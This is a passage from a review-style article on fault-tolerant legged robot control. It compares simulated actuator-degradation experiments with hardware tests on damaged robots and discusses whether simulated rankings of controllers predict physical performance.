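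### Weakened motors without hardware

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) used no hardware in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*. They give each joint a health value $h$ between 0 and 1 and multiply the joint's command by $h$. A network called HealthNet estimates these values from the last ten steps and passes them to the controller.

The test robots include the two-dimensional Walker from the DeepMind Control Suite and two three-dimensional robots, the four-legged Go2 and the two-legged Cassie. The experimenters degraded up to three of the Walker's six joints and up to eight joints on the others, with health values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0. The table gives mean returns over all these conditions and three training runs.

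| Simulated task | Ordinary controller | Trained with weak joints | Trained with weak joints and HealthNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |

The three controllers finished in the same order on all eight locomotion tasks, four two-dimensional and four three-dimensional. This is some evidence that a ranking on a two-dimensional robot can hold on a more realistic one, though it covers only three controllers. The size of the gain differed between robots, with HealthNet leading the second-best controller by 21 per cent on the walking Walker and 209 per cent on Cassie.

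The faults weren't quite the same either. On the Walker, zero health means zero torque. On Go2 and Cassie, Zhang and colleagues scaled the offset from the default pose,

$$q^{\text{ref}} = q_0 + s\,h\,a,$$

where $q_0$ is the default angle, $a$ the controller's command and $s$ a constant. At $h = 0$ the low-level controller still pulls the joint towards $q_0$ with its full strength. This resembles a stuck joint more than a dead motor, and intermediate values shorten the commanded movement without weakening the motor. Zhang and colleagues leave hardware, joint locking, gradual degradation, delay and combined sensor and motor faults to future work.

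### Legged robots with locked joints and missing limbs

Several groups have tested damaged legged robots outside simulation. In *Saving the Limping* (2022), a controller drove a physical quadruped with one joint locked. For safety, the researchers tested only forward movement.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains one controller, whose memory can span many seconds and include earlier falls, on about 100,000 randomly generated robots. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a quadruped built from five modules, each with its own motor, battery and sensors. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate expert network for each fault and a detector that chooses between the networks. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive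 Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) lets the controller adjust the robot's stepping frequency after a motor loses power. That robot, Kyon, weighs 68 kg, more than four times as much as the simulated Hopper.

| | Faults tested on hardware | Faults tested only in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | locked knee; one or two locked legs; disabled wheels; added mass; stilts; lower legs cut off | none (the simulated comparison used intact robots) |
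| Yu and colleagues | one hind limb, both hind limbs, or all but one module removed | other amputations; dead modules left attached |
| Turrisi and colleagues | both hind legs off, on flat ground; one hind leg off, on rocks | front leg off |
| Gravina and colleagues | rear knee without power, on flat ground | power loss in the other joints; all faults on steps and ramps |

These tests are good evidence that control of a damaged robot can transfer from simulation. The LocoFormer test is the most striking because the training included no three-legged robots. With a knee locked, the quadruped tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked after two to three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped in place until it began to move along by swinging its thighs widely. This took seven to eight seconds according to the paper's text, but tens of seconds according to a figure caption.

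It is much less clear how reliably these controllers work on physical robots. Liu and colleagues give no number of physical trials or success rate, and the hardware tests by Turrisi and colleagues and by Gravina and colleagues are also demonstrations. The quantitative comparisons in those last two studies come from simulation, one with 8,192 simulated robots and the other with 1,024 for each of five trained controllers. Gravina and colleagues' physical test used a knee failure, which they found generally the hardest fault to handle, but the ground was easy.

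Yu and colleagues compared two controllers on damaged hardware. The controller trained for amputation moved the robot further than the original controller in all three cases. Training had covered the same numbers of missing limbs, and the damage they call previously unseen differed in where along the module they made the cut. The controller also kept receiving readings from the severed modules, whereas a leg lost from an ordinary robot couldn't send any.

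Many of the faults tested on physical robots were imitations of damage. Liu and colleagues locked the knee by fixing its target angle in software, and Turrisi and colleagues switched the hind legs off and later back on. In both tests, the sensors and gears presumably still worked. LocoFormer's wheels were "locked" by setting their gains to zero, which would normally leave a wheel free to turn unless friction in the drive held it. The amputations, including the removed leg in the test by Nagabandi and colleagues, are closer to real damage.

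### Do simulated scores predict physical ones?

A successful transfer shows that one controller works in both settings. To use simulation for choosing between controllers, the better one in simulation also has to be the better one on the robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed measuring this with the ordinary correlation coefficient,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}},$$

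where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the simulated and physical scores of controller $i$. As *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) puts it, a value near zero means that simulated results offer little guidance about the real world.

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation controllers on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of the same room. The correlation between simulated and physical success rates was only 0.18. Controllers had learned to slide along simulated walls, while the physical robot stopped when it hit one. After the team changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. The airborne cheetahs described earlier exploited their simulator in a similar way, and a damaged robot's controller could also exploit soft joint limits.

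For robot arms, the correlation between simulated and physical results also depends on how closely the simulation matches the physical task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real set-up. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 physical tasks. The flat robots resemble the general benchmark more than the matched simulations, but this is an argument by analogy because the robot arms don't walk.

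The closest evidence for legged robots comes from an undamaged humanoid. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) ranked 13 controllers that made the Unitree G1 step in place, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The rank correlation between the two was below 0.25. The controllers came from late stages of two training runs, so they may have been too similar to rank reliably. The true correlation is also very uncertain because there were only 13 controllers.

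They then tested five other controllers on foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, and imitated the disturbance in simulation by pushing the feet and ankles. When the reward covered posture and joint movement as well as torso stability, the simulated and physical rankings agreed perfectly. When it covered only torso stability, the correlation was −0.3. With only five controllers, −0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero, but the contrast suggests that whether a simulation predicts physical rankings can depend on the reward used.

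The correlation could well be lower for damaged robots than for healthy ones. A robot with a dead leg drags its body, slides its feet and runs into joint stops, and these contacts are hard to simulate. Turrisi and colleagues gave up on a standard method of estimating the robot's speed because it relies on assumptions about ground contact that may fail when two legs are dead.

### What the simple robots are good for

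The best reason to use HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d is that they allow experiments that would be impractical on hardware. Zhang and colleagues tested each Walker controller under 6,180 health conditions across four tasks. On a physical robot, testing one controller once under every condition would take 103 hours at one minute per trial, not counting repeats or repairs. Simulation also let Pinto and colleagues train 50 controllers per robot, enough to distinguish a better method from a lucky training run.

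Simulation also lets experimenters change one thing at a time. They can halve one motor's strength while keeping the ground, the battery and every other joint exactly the same, and then undo the damage. This helps answer questions about mechanism, such as whether memory helps a controller that has trained with the same faults. Experimenters can also use the flat robots to screen methods before testing them on hardware. If a complicated method can't beat simple mixing on several altered Walkers, there is less reason to risk a physical robot on it, although this screening will probably reject some methods that would have worked on hardware.

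### The study that is missing

To measure how well simulated fault tests predict performance on a damaged physical robot, a study would need one physical legged robot, an accurate simulation of it and a two-dimensional simulated robot with comparable faults. It would run about 12 controllers of varied design and quality on all three robots, both healthy and with each of five faults, such as a dead knee motor, a locked knee, a half-strength hip, extra mass and a missing lower leg. The controllers would need retraining for the two-dimensional robot, so results from that robot would allow a comparison of methods but not of individual networks. Ten physical trials per combination of controller and condition, run in random order, would total 720 trials, or 24 hours at two minutes each.

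The correlation should be calculated separately for each fault. Pooling the faults would inflate it, because a severe fault lowers every controller's score in both settings, even if the simulated scores don't predict which controllers do better on the physical robot. The analysis should also include rank correlations, because the ordinary coefficient can be unstable when controllers have similar success rates, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). Twelve controllers would still give only a rough estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.04 to 0.87.

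The controllers' scores on the simulated healthy robot are an essential baseline. If they predict performance on the damaged physical robot as well as the scores from simulated faults do, simulating the fault doesn't help choose a controller. Comparing the flat and three-dimensional simulations would also show how much less predictive the simpler, flat robots are.

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests enough controllers under matching simulated and physical faults to correlate the results. Yang and colleagues ran matching faults in simulation and on hardware, but they tested only two controllers, on a robotic hand. Khor and Weng tested enough controllers for a rough correlation, but their humanoid was undamaged.
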